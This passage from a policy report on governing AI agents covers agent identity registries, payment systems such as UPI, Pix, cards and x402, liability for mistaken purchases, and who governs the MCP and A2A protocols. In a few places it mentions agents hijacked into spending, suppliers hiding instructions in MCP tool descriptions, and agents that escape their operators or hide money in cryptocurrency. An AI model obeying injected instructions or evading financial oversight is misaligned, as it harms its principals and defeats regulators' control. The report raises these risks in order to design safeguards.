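They call the identifiers "pairwise", a term from login standards such as OpenID Connect, where each website receives a different identifier for the same user. If the registry worked this way, the box supplier and the flour supplier would know the bakery's agent by different numbers and could not combine their records to study the bakery's purchases. But if the agent cheated both of them, they could not tell from the numbers that the same agent was responsible. Only the registry could link the two numbers, so investigators would rely on it more and thieves would have more reason to target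 it.

Hadfield and colleagues say the system could begin with existing standards and would need no new law or government body. That is plausible for ordinary purchases, where the supplier itself would suffer from a fraud, but less convincing for dangerous uses. Because checking is optional, an operator with bad intentions could leave its agent unregistered and look for a seller that doesn't check. A company that rents out AI chips earns money from its customers and may bear little of the harm they cause, so it has limited reason to turn them away. A law may have to require the check for such transactions.

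There could also be many registries. Companies already sell "know your agent" services, but Otsuka and colleagues report that products for issuing and verifying agents' identities use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities. Competition might improve the service, but it could also lead principals to choose the least demanding registry. The record of TRUSTe suggests that whoever decides which registries to accept would need to inspect their checks.

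### What a registry can learn

The operator of a registry that answers live queries can see which suppliers a principal deals with, how often and when, even without seeing any orders. Signed credentials and downloaded revocation lists avoid this, because the supplier never has to ask the registry about a particular agent.

The credential should also contain as little as possible. Birch argues that a merchant usually needs only a few facts about a customer, for instance that they are real, are old enough and agreed to the purchase, and that European data protection law should stop the merchant from learning the rest. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. The bakery's agent could use one to prove that its limit is at least 300 euros without revealing that it is 500, which would help it negotiate.

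Some records have to link agents to their principals, or nobody could trace a harmful agent. Hadfield and colleagues would leave these records in escrow with the neutral third party mentioned earlier. An operator could further reduce the risk from a break-in by giving the identities and the activity records to separate bodies, so that a single break-in would expose only one set.

Principals could also monitor who looks at their records. Estonia lets residents see which agencies have viewed their data. The service covers 22 databases, and a bill would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the security service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The justice minister said the service had helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. People under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings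 ended, and an agent registry would probably need the same exception.

### Verify, BankID and Aadhaar

Three identity schemes for people show how much a scheme's success depends on what the issuer already knows about them. Britain's GOV.UK Verify, which opened fully in 2016, paid private companies to confirm people's identities for government websites. People chose a company, such as Experian or Barclays, and the government wrote the rules. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in its 2019 *Investigation into Verify* that 3.6 million people had signed up, against a target of 25 million by 2020. The business case had assumed that 90% of attempts to verify an identity would succeed, but 48% did. Among claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the figure was 38%. Nineteen government services used Verify, compared with the 46 planned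 by March 2018. The government closed it in 2023.

Sweden's banks created BankID in 2003 and still own it. It has more than 8 million users in a country of fewer than 11 million people. The banks had two advantages over Verify's companies. They had already checked their customers, as the law requires, and every registered resident has a personal identity number that banks and public bodies share. Britain has no such number and no national identity card, so Verify's companies had to combine evidence from passports, driving licences and credit files. Benefit claimants were probably less likely to have all of these. People also had a reason to enrol in BankID because they used it for everyday banking, whereas most people use government websites only a few times a year.

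India's Aadhaar is a public scheme. A government authority collects fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, checks that the person has not enrolled before and assigns a twelve-digit number. It has issued more than 1.3 billion numbers. The scheme reached many people who had no other widely accepted ID, but some people were still excluded even when enrolment was nearly universal. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, where some shops began to require a fingerprint check before handing out subsidised food. The check did not reduce losses to corruption on average, and it cut benefits by about 10% for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number.

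BankID excludes newcomers without a Swedish identity number and people whom no participating bank accepts as customers. Because so many services rely on it, a bank's decision about a customer can also cut that person off from public services. The Swedish government has commissioned a state-issued alternative. Agents would make this exclusion more serious, because a person who couldn't get an ID also couldn't send an agent to any business that required an ID.

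The schemes also handled privacy differently. Verify sent each login through a central hub, so the company confirming a person's identity did not learn which government service they were using. But Brandão and colleagues showed in 2015 that a compromised hub could link a person's visits to different services and even impersonate that person. BankID's operator and the banks handle the logins themselves, so users depend on them not to misuse the records. In India, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare payments, but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. The court also limited how long the authority could keep records of Aadhaar's use. The authority also introduced tokens that differ between organisations, like pairwise identifiers for agents.

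Aadhaar's method of preventing duplicates would not work for agents, because they have no fingerprints and anyone can create more of them. A registry could check for duplicate principals instead. It could then limit how many agents each principal runs, or at least detect when one person has registered ten thousand.

### Does the state have to be the issuer?

The case for the state is that only it can create a legal person. A company exists because it is entered in a public register, and courts decide who must pay for the harm it causes. A private registry can only copy these records. The state also decides what kinds of entity can be legal persons. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's congress is considering a law for companies that people would own but only agents would operate, and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. If such a company caused more harm than it could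 pay for, even an accurate credential linking an agent to it would be of little use to the victim.

Chan's analysis implies a reply, which is that governments need only make their IDs checkable. BankID supports this, since the Swedish state supplies the identity number and the banks issue the credentials. Verify illustrates the risk when private issuers have no common official record to check against. Neither case suggests that the state must issue every credential, and it would be a poor issuer for agents because it doesn't know which model an agent is running or when its owner has changed its instructions.

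A supplier would need more than a published key to check an ID, however. It would also need to know that the bakery exists and that the person who signed the mandate may act for it. Estonia has a public service for checking who may represent a company. Many other countries record company directors but offer no equally convenient way to confirm an employee's authority. Suppliers would also need to know which keys belong to which government. The EU has lists of approved providers of electronic signatures in each member state, but no equivalent covers the world. The bakery's agent could therefore prove its principal's identity more easily to a Portuguese supplier than to a Vietnamese one, unless both suppliers trusted a private registry that checked the official records in both countries.

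## Payments: whose system an agent pays through

Even if a supplier trusts the bakery's credential, the agent still has to pay the supplier through somebody's system. Shareholders own the largest card networks, banks jointly own India's most popular payment system, and Brazil's central bank runs its own. The decisions of these owners and operators affect which agents can pay, what a sale costs the seller and whether a buyer can recover money after a mistake.

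### One card payment from mandate to settlement

Suppose the bakery's agent pays for 300 euros' worth of cake boxes by card. Card networks differ in the details, but a typical agent payment works as follows:

1. The owner links the bakery's card to the agent and sets the mandate, with its cap of 500 euros an order. The bank confirms that the owner agrees, for example through a prompt on a phone. This is the only point at which a person has to give permission.
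2. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for this agent. The bakery can cancel the token without replacing its card.
3. The agent sends the supplier the token and a signed order. The supplier can check the signature against the network's list of approved agents.
4. The supplier's payment company sends a request through the card network to the bakery's bank.
5. The network or the bank compares the amount with the cap, and the bank checks the balance. Both look for signs of fraud. The bank then approves or refuses the payment, usually within seconds.
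6. The network calculates what the banks owe one another, and they settle a day or more later.
7. If the boxes never arrive, the bakery can ask its bank for a refund. The bank may then take the money back from the supplier's payment company, a process known as a chargeback.

When the bank approves a payment, it normally knows the amount, the seller and the seller's line of business, but not which items are being bought. It can enforce the 500-euro cap, but it can't tell whether the agent bought cake boxes or gift bags. A mandate for "packaging" therefore works only if the supplier, or someone else who can read the order, checks the order against it.

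Cards leave some time to correct mistakes, because approval comes before settlement. In an instant payment system the supplier has the money within seconds, so most checks have to happen before payment. India's central bank has proposed a pause of up to one hour before some large transfers between people, according to NDTV's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Pause For High-Value UPI Payments*. Senders could cancel a mistaken payment during the pause. Payments to merchants would remain instant, so the pause would not help a business whose agent had ordered from the wrong shop.

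### The private routes and their owners

Banks built the card networks. Bank of America launched the BankAmericard in 1958 and began licensing it to other banks in 1966. Those banks disliked depending on a competitor, so in 1970 Bank of America passed control to a company that the participating banks owned together. The company took the name Visa in 1976. Mastercard also began as a group of banks. AI developers might be just as reluctant to rely on a rival's agent registry, and joint ownership could reassure them. But the banks' joint ownership of the card networks ended when Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa did the same in 2008, partly in response to lawsuits over fees that competing banks had set together.

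Visa and Mastercard now keep registers of agents as well as rules for cards. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its messages to a shop, which checks the signature against a key that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues tokens to agents that Mastercard has registered. Fraud can drive shops and cardholders away, so the networks have more reason to check agents carefully than telephone companies had when they graded calls. The registers would also let a network shut out a competitor's agent or a lawful business it would rather not serve.

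Munday's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, describes agent payments as fragmented, with some identity standards that work only on particular card networks. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, announced that they were working on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework to address this. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), it would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise agents across different payment systems. Each company would still run its own approval process, so an agent that one network rejected might still be able to pay through another. Singapore's central bank convened the platform on which the three are collaborating, a very limited role for a public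 body.

Other companies have written protocols for the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, divides the evidence for a purchase into signed mandates. One records what the user asked for and on what conditions, and another lists the exact basket and price. The user signs the basket if they are present; otherwise, the agent has to stay within the conditions they signed earlier. The mandates could give a bank or an arbitrator details of the basket, which a card payment normally lacks. In the same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) so that people could buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT. The shop receives a token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount.

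AP2 and ACP do not move money, so a purchase that begins with either protocol still has to settle through a card network or another payment system, whose owner sets the fees and refund rules. A company can therefore offer an open checkout protocol while its customers still depend on a closed payment system.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took a different approach with x402, which it introduced in 2025. The name comes from 402, a little-used web status code meaning "payment required". When an agent requests a page or data, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. An intermediary checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, and the server releases the data. The agent needs no card or account with the seller. It cannot reverse the payment through a chargeback,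 so a refund depends on the seller's goodwill or on an escrow arrangement made in advance. Anyone may use the protocol, but important parts of the system remain in private hands, since one company issues the stablecoin and another often acts as the intermediary.

### Launches are easier to count than purchases

Most of the public figures on agent payments describe launches, partners, forecasts or intentions. Pine Labs, an Indian payments company, introduced the P3P protocol in June 2026. *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026) cites a forecast that the global market for agent commerce will reach $65 billion by 2033, but names only one platform that had gone live, Gullak, which sells digital gold. Its customers can tell an agent to buy when gold reaches a chosen price. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that Mastercard has announced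 its first authenticated agent transaction in India, but a first transaction is a demonstration and doesn't show demand.

Survey evidence suggests that consumers may come to want AI to shop for them. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. People often overstate what they will do with a product they haven't tried, but the early popularity of shopping on Meta's Muse makes these responses more credible.

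Counts of blockchain payments are especially easy to misread. Transactions on x402 surged in October 2025, largely because people were using it to buy newly created speculative tokens. A single program can also send thousands of payments of a fraction of a cent, so the number of transactions is a poor measure of how many people use agents or what they buy.

### India's bank-owned network

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay shops and one another directly from their bank accounts, through any of several phone apps. It handled 86.7% of the country's payments by number in the first half of 2026 (IANS, *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes*, 2026). ISAS (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, reported that UPI carried 23.66 billion payments in July. At that rate it would carry about 284 billion a year, more than the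 roughly 258 billion Visa processed worldwide in its 2025 financial year. If agents made one in a thousand UPI payments, they would make almost 24 million a month.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) writes UPI's rules and runs its central system. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, set it up with an association of banks in 2008. NPCI is a non-profit company owned by banks and payment firms. Its ownership resembles that of the early Visa, but its public supervisor is much stronger. The RBI licenses NPCI and must approve major changes. NPCI says its three subsidiaries also needed the RBI's approval. A six-member board within the RBI, half of it nominated by the central government, now oversees payment systems.

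Private companies run most of the apps. Manur (2026), in *Zero MDR for UPI no More (Maybe?)*, reports that PhonePe and Google Pay together handle roughly 83% of UPI payments, and attributes this partly to a ban on merchant fees that began in January 2020. New apps could not easily compete when payments brought in no revenue. Agents could make this concentration more important, because a company whose app already holds a customer's payment permissions could make its own agent the default. An NPCI rule would limit each app to 30% of payments, but Manur considers it blunt and misconceived.

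In August 2026 the government moved to replace the ban with a power to decide which payments stay free. Manur wanted it to exempt small payments and let competition set the price of the rest, because lobbying would shape any official rate. In September the government set a rate anyway. From 15 October, merchants would pay a fee of 0.4%, capped at 300 rupees, on UPI payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21) (Mondal, *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000*, 2026). Opposition politicians accused the prime minister of surrendering to American pressure, and the ruling party accused them of spreading fake news (The Pioneer, *UPI over Rs 2,000 gets 0.4% MDR*, 2026). That reaction lends some support to Manur's concern, because a government that sets the price of payments has to defend it at elections, while a company can change its prices quietly.

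Public involvement has made it easier to pool information about fraud. Rao (2026) reports in *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* that the Reserve Bank of India is speeding up the introduction of the India Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, a shared system that would send warnings among banks in real time. Eight banks were testing it in September. Developers of AI agents have no comparable system.

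### How UPI lets someone else spend

UPI already has several ways to delegate spending. UPI Circle lets an account holder authorise a second user to pay from the account. NPCI designed it for people such as relatives and household staff. It limited second users with full delegation to 5,000 rupees a payment and 15,000 a month, while under partial delegation the account holder approves each payment. NPCI has since opened Circle to devices and software, which laid the foundation for agent payments, according to Mondaq's *Enabling Delegated Payments on UPI Rails*.

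With Reserve Pay, the customer sets aside a sum in their own account, and a merchant can take several payments from it. Apetrei reports that banks were limiting each reserve to about $105 for up to 90 days. Reserving money would also stop a hijacked agent from getting around the bakery's cap with repeated orders of 490 euros. If the bakery had reserved 1,000 euros for the agent, the first two orders would use up 980 and the system would refuse the third. The loss can't exceed the reserve, though the bakery can't spend that money on anything else in the meantime.

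The third method is a standing mandate, like those people use for subscriptions. Under the current rules, set out in RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), the customer has to pass an extra identity check to register the mandate and to make the first payment. Later payments of up to 15,000 rupees need no further check, but the bank has to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each one, and the customer can opt out. The notice is a strong protection against unwanted subscriptions, but a day's delay could defeat the purpose if an agent is trying to buy in a one-day sale, or to buy gold when it reaches a certain price. The customer's other spending limits don't apply to payments under a mandate. This avoids interrupted subscriptions, but it would remove a useful second barrier if an agent misbehaved.

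### The protocol that NPCI postponed

Merchants can't use any of these methods to check whether the software on the other end is a legitimate agent. NPCI has been developing the Unified Agent Protocol to fill that gap. It would let agents register, prove who they are and show what their users have allowed them to buy, without changing the underlying payment system. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), users are likely to automate frequent, low-value purchases first. Apetrei lists spending limits, records for auditors and a liability framework among the planned features. Unlike Estonia's agent codes, the registration would not give an agent an official identity for use outside the payment system.

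NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry late the evening before that it would not. According to Business Standard's unnamed sources, the RBI had yet to clear the protocol, and NPCI would spend the next few months working on user protection, governance standards and who is liable when agents go wrong. One source said existing payment rules assume a human user. By early December there had been no report that the RBI had approved the protocol or that NPCI had launched it.

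The delay shows that the RBI can stop a risky system before the public starts to depend on it. The American telephone regulator, by contrast, proposed close supervision of call signatures only years after making them compulsory. But postponing the common protocol has not kept agents off UPI. Pine Labs' P3P extends UPI's existing mandates to payments that agents trigger, which need a single approval at the start. In October 2025, NPCI itself had joined OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay in a private test of agent payments (PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*). As the delay continues, more merchants may build for a private protocol, and it could become harder to persuade them to switch.

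### Central banks as operators

Brazil's central bank went further than India's. It owns and operates Pix, an instant payment system launched in November 2020, and it required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join. Individuals pay nothing for ordinary transfers. Merchants pay about 0.22% on average, a rate that Manur attributes to competition among the companies that serve them. Since 2025 Pix has also supported standing authorisations for regular payments, which could be adapted for agents much as India's mandates have been.

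The central bank also regulates Pix's competitors. In June 2020, less than five months before Pix opened, it suspended a new WhatsApp payment service that used Visa and Mastercard. It did not allow transfers through WhatsApp until the following year. It said it wanted to preserve competition, and a messaging company with so many users could well have dominated payments. Even so, any company would find it hard to trust a regulator that was about to compete with it. If a government ran a payment system for agents, it would be better for a separate body to decide whether private alternatives could operate.

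In the United States, The Clearing House, a company owned by large commercial banks, launched an instant payment network called RTP in 2017. Many smaller banks did not want to depend on a company that their largest competitors owned. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, opened a public network, FedNow, in July 2023. FedNow carried only about 1.5 million payments in 2024, compared with about 340 million on RTP, but it gave small banks an alternative if The Clearing House treated them badly.

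FedNow and RTP don't connect directly, so a bank that has joined only one can't send an instant payment to a bank that has joined only the other. Some banks therefore pay to belong to both. An agent would have to identify which network could reach each supplier, or use a payment company that did so.

| Route | Who owns or launched it | How a buyer can get money back |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard | Shareholders; formerly banks | Chargeback through the bank |
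| AP2, ACP | Google; OpenAI and Stripe | Depends on the payment rail |
| x402 | Coinbase | Only if the seller or an escrow service returns it |
| UPI | NPCI, which banks and payment firms own | Dispute through the bank |
| Pix | Brazil's central bank | Request to the bank, with a special procedure for fraud |
| RTP | The Clearing House, which large banks own | Bank can request a return |
| FedNow | US Federal Reserve | Bank can request a return |

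### What a 10-cent purchase costs

Agents may want to buy things that cost very little, such as one news article or a single database query. Stripe's standard US fee for online card payments is 2.9% of the price plus 30 cents. On a 10-cent sale the fee is 30.29 cents, so the seller loses about 20 cents. The price has to exceed 30.9 cents before the seller keeps anything, and $14.29 before the fee falls below 5% of the price.

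Nearly all of the cost of a very small payment comes from the fixed fee. Indian merchants paid card fees of between 0.9% and 2% in 2025, according to India TV's *Will UPI transactions be costly?* (2025). At 2% with no fixed fee, the charge on a 10-cent sale would be only a fifth of a cent. When FedNow opened, it charged the sender's bank 4.5 cents a transfer, so even a public system can be too expensive for very small purchases.

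On UPI the same purchase would be worth about 9.5 rupees, far below the 2,000-rupee threshold, so the merchant would pay no fee. HDFC Bank's *New UPI Rules 2026* says recurring payments under UPI's AutoPay mandates also remain free. If the government classed agents' purchases as AutoPay payments, even large ones might be exempt.

Somebody still has to pay for UPI's computers and staff. In the financial year 2024–25 the Indian government gave banks and payment firms 0.15% of the value of small merchants' UPI sales of up to 2,000 rupees, under a scheme estimated to cost 15 billion rupees (PMIndia's *Cabinet approves incentive scheme for promotion of low-value BHIM-UPI transactions*). On a 10-cent sale that is 0.015 cents. The RBI reports that the number of payments in India more than quadrupled over five years while their total value nearly doubled, so the average payment had more than halved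 before agents arrived. Billions of tiny agent purchases would add to the cost of running the system without adding any fees.

The threshold also lets agents help merchants avoid the fee by splitting payments. A merchant who sells goods for 30,000 rupees in one payment owes a fee of 120 rupees, but would owe nothing on fifteen payments of 2,000 rupees. Few human customers would put up with making fifteen payments, but an agent could easily do it. To prevent this, the rules would need to treat linked payments as one sale.

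Sellers who use cards can spread the fixed fee over many purchases by billing in batches. A hundred purchases of 10 cents, charged together as $10, cost 59 cents in fees, or about 0.6 cents each. But the buyer then needs a running account with the seller or an intermediary, and an agent that visits hundreds of sites once each will rarely have one. Such one-off purchases are the most convincing case for x402, provided that the blockchain and the intermediary charge very little.

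### Fixed rules around an unpredictable agent

A payment system has to be deterministic, so that the same instruction always has the same result. An AI agent is not deterministic and may phrase a request differently each time or try another route when the first one fails. Munday warns that agents could generate excessive payment requests or unintended transactions. If the bakery's agent sends a 300-euro order, receives no answer because of a network fault, and sends it again, the bakery might pay twice. A standard remedy is to give each order a unique number and refuse to process the same number twice. That fails if the agent starts over and creates a new order, so the system also needs a limit on total spending.

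Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, divide a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, an agent works out what its user wants. In the authorisation layer, somebody decides whether the payment may go ahead. In the settlement layer, the money moves and the payment becomes final. They see room for AI in interpreting what a user wants, but argue that authorisation and settlement must keep their fixed rules. For example, an agent could choose which cake boxes offer the best value, but a fixed rule would check that a price of 300 is below a spending limit of 500.

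Banks already use statistical models to spot fraud, so authorisation is not completely rule-bound. The principle is still workable if a fraud model can block a payment that the mandate allows but can never approve one that the mandate forbids.

Munday also asks whether a central authority should set the standards for agent payments, and whether it should make agent identity compulsory, much as banks must already check their customers, but leaves both questions open. India is a favourable case for a central standard because one system, run by one organisation, carries most payments. Where cards, bank transfers and stablecoins compete, a single compulsory protocol would be riskier, because a mistake in it would affect all of them. A public authority could instead specify what any mandate must contain, such as the payer, the agent, the total limit, the expiry date and a way to cancel, and let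 companies design the messages.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Munday says that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for what it does. That is a sensible starting point, since an agent can't pay damages. But how the loss is divided among the buyer, the bank, the seller and the developer still depends on what went wrong.

If a hijacked agent spends 5,000 euros because the bank had the mandate but failed to apply its 500-euro cap, the bakery has a good claim for a refund. If the agent instead misreads a description and buys 300 euros' worth of boxes in the wrong size, the payment is within the mandate and the supplier has delivered what the agent ordered. The bakery will probably bear that loss unless the supplier accepts returns or the developer's contract promises compensation.

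The hardest case is a hijacked agent that pays a fraudster 400 euros, using a valid token and staying below the cap, for a purchase its owner never wanted. Under the American rules for electronic transfers from bank accounts, if a consumer gives someone the means to make payments, those payments generally count as authorised even when that person exceeds their instructions. This holds until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The drafters had people such as relatives and co-workers in mind. If courts applied the rule to agents, consumers could be liable for purchases they had explicitly told an agent not to make.

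European Union law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly. It also entitles consumers to a refund of a payment the seller initiated if they had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. That right could cover some agent purchases, but businesses can sign away many of these protections in their bank contracts, so the bakery would need to check its own. In India, the RBI's limits on customers' liability for unauthorised payments also apply to standing mandates, but this does not settle whether a hijacked agent's payment counts as unauthorised.

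Who bears losses also affects how much effort goes into preventing them. Since the early 1970s, US law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which gave banks a strong reason to invest in fraud detection. But if banks had to refund every regretted purchase by an agent, users would have little reason to set careful limits. A workable division might make users liable for the agent's ordinary mistakes within the mandate, banks for anything beyond it, and developers for hijackings that reasonable security would have prevented. Such hijackings would be difficult to prove without good records of what the agent had read before it paid. NPCI's decision to work on liability before launching its protocol therefore looks well judged, even if it delays the launch by some months.

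### Restricting agents' access to money

Spending limits protect a principal from its own agent, but they do little about an agent whose operator wants it to gather as much money as possible, or one that has escaped its operator's control. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to pass compliance checks before they transact, restrict the kinds of transactions they may make, and set up procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

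They also raise the main objection to their own proposal, that overly restrictive rules may drive agents to cryptocurrencies. Visible wrongdoing could then fall while the most dangerous agents escaped the rules.

The objection is strongest for cryptocurrencies that no company controls, such as bitcoin. The issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, and have done so at the request of the police. An agent usually has to use an exchange that checks its customers to convert tokens into ordinary money. These controls don't cover everything, because an agent could pay other agents or willing people in tokens and never convert them. But they make it harder to spend a large hoard than to accumulate one, and a regulator could concentrate on the points where agents exchange tokens for bank deposits, rented computers or physical goods.

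Hadfield and colleagues consider it too burdensome to extend identity checks across the whole economy. They suggest that developers start by training agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a human explicitly asks for them. This would take little work, and it would stop a well-behaved agent from choosing an unsupervised payment system because its fees were lower. It would also bring developers into conflict with services that accept only x402. The rule would work best on the least dangerous agents, because an operator who wants an agent to hide money can tell it to use cryptocurrency, or remove the training from a model that anyone can download.

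## Communication protocols and access to websites

The bakery's agent can now prove whom it acts for and pay for the boxes, but it still has to read the supplier's stock list and place the order. Two protocols are becoming the usual way to do this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents. The same American consortium maintains both. Neither protocol requires a shop's website to respond to agents.

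### How an agent uses a tool

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to reduce the work of connecting AI systems to other software. Connecting ten agents to twenty tools could take 200 separate pieces of code without a common protocol, but only 30 with one, because each agent and each tool needs to support only the protocol.

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that calls them. If the box supplier ran an MCP server, the exchange might go as follows:

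1. The bakery's client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. One entry is a stock checker, with a description of what it does and a note that it needs a product code and a quantity.
3. The AI model reads the description and decides to use the tool. The client sends a call that names the stock checker and gives the code for cake boxes and the quantity 400.
4. The server returns the result, which is that 350 boxes are in stock and more will arrive on Thursday.
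5. The agent decides whether to order 350 now or wait.

The supplier chooses which tools to offer agents, so it could provide one for checking stock but none for placing orders. It also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, so a dishonest supplier could hide instructions in them.

MCP also lets clients and servers connect without earlier contact. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that developers traditionally register an application with a service in advance, which establishes some trust. Without that step, an attacker can more easily trick a user into granting access. As one remedy, MCP's maintainers have proposed registries of trusted software, which would again raise the question of who runs them.

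### How one agent gives work to another

A tool performs a defined operation, whereas another agent can take a loose request, ask questions about it and work on it for hours. A2A is designed for that kind of exchange. Suppose the bakery's agent wants a haulier's agent to collect the boxes:

1. The bakery's agent reads the haulier's Agent Card to learn what the haulier's agent can do and how to reach it.
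2. It sends a request to collect 400 boxes on Thursday for no more than 80 euros.
3. The haulier's agent opens a numbered task and marks it as in progress.
4. It finds that the only free van would arrive at 6 a.m., so it marks the task as needing input and asks whether that is acceptable.
5. The bakery's agent agrees, quoting the task number.
6. The haulier's agent marks the task as complete and returns a booking confirmation.

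The bakery's agent doesn't learn which model the haulier uses or how the haulier plans its routes. This protects the haulier's business secrets, but the bakery has to judge the haulier's agent by its answers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority behind it was valid. If the van never comes, the task record will show what the two agents agreed, but a court may still have to decide whether the agreement binds the haulier.

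### From two companies to one foundation

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The transfer included its specifications, developer kits and tools, according to Techzine. A stable version released in March 2026 added signed Agent Cards.

MCP belonged to Anthropic until 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), or AAIF, to take over MCP and two other projects. These were goose, Block's program for running agents, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for files that tell coding agents how a project works. A2A joined them in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that having the protocols in one place could make it easier for businesses to switch between AI providers.

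The companies had good reason to give the protocols away. A competitor will hesitate to build on a protocol that its rival can change without notice, just as banks hesitated to depend on Bank of America's card. Manik Surtani, AAIF's chief technology officer, told a conference in October that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). A company also loses little money by giving up a protocol if it earns its money from the models and cloud services that use it.

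In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation in either company's chatbot. Nalley, who chairs AAIF's board, credits the foundation with this project, but the two companies had published the proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, and OpenAI had supported MCP since spring 2025. The foundation may have made the cooperation easier to sustain, but network effects had already given both companies a reason to cooperate.

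### Who pays for the foundation and who votes

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is what the Linux Foundation calls a directed fund, in which members pay into a common budget and a board decides how to spend it. AAIF publishes its membership fees. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs another $5,000 to $20,000 for those that haven't already joined.

| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Seat on the Governing Board |
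|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | Shared, by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | None listed |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

All eight Platinum places are taken, so no other company can currently buy a guaranteed seat. The holders, all American, are Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they pay at least $2.8 million in dues. The 18 Gold members that joined in February 2026 together pay at least $3.6 million, but they share representation with the other Gold members. An executive from the online shopping company Shopify represented the whole tier at the time. A business the size of the bakery could join for $10,000, including its Linux Foundation membership,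 and take part in working groups.

Nalley works for AWS, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists a Google manager as treasurer. The board appointed a Technical Committee with one member from each Platinum company. Anthropic's representative chairs the committee and Microsoft's is co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A new project needs a majority vote of the committee (five of eight members) and then the board's approval.

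The committee mainly admits projects and does not write the protocols. The charter of LF Edge (2021), a sister fund at the Linux Foundation, leaves the governance of each technical project to that project's own charter. Credal's *What Is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)?* notes that AAIF projects similarly keep their own maintainers and processes. When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the project's governance would stay the same. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic employee who helped create the protocol, was still its lead maintainer in October 2026. A company can therefore give up ownership of a protocol and keep much of its influence over the design, because its staff understand the protocol best and have time to work on it.

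Public proposals and discussions limit that influence because competitors can see an unfair change coming. The licences also limit it by letting anyone copy a protocol and develop a separate version. Large companies acting together could credibly threaten to do this, but a small company's threat would be weak because few others would adopt its version.

### The missing public members

The Agentic AI Foundation says its purpose is to advance "the public interest in agentic AI innovation", but nobody in its structure has the specific job of representing that interest. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, its 190 members in May 2026 included government agencies, national laboratories and universities. Any that are Associates can propose working groups and join technical discussions but can't vote. A consumer group that joined for free would be in the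 same position.

ICANN's board can't easily reject advice that no government opposed. AAIF's published membership terms contain no similar rule. Its Technical Committee meets every two weeks in sessions that anyone can watch, and it publishes recordings. Outsiders can therefore learn what the committee is planning, but this is of limited use without a way to raise objections that the members have to answer.

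For many decisions this hardly matters. Engineers from competing companies are well qualified to decide how a server should describe its tools, and the public has little at stake in the answer. It matters more when a design choice moves costs or risks onto people outside the membership. Nalley lists working groups on identity and trust, agentic commerce, and the tracing of what agents do, all of which could affect consumers. For example, a shopping protocol might make it optional for an agent to tell its user that a seller paid to appear first. Sellers and developers could easily agree on that if no one in the group represented shoppers. A few voting seats for consumer and security organisations, with their expenses paid from members' dues, would be a cheap improvement.

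### Ten projects by October

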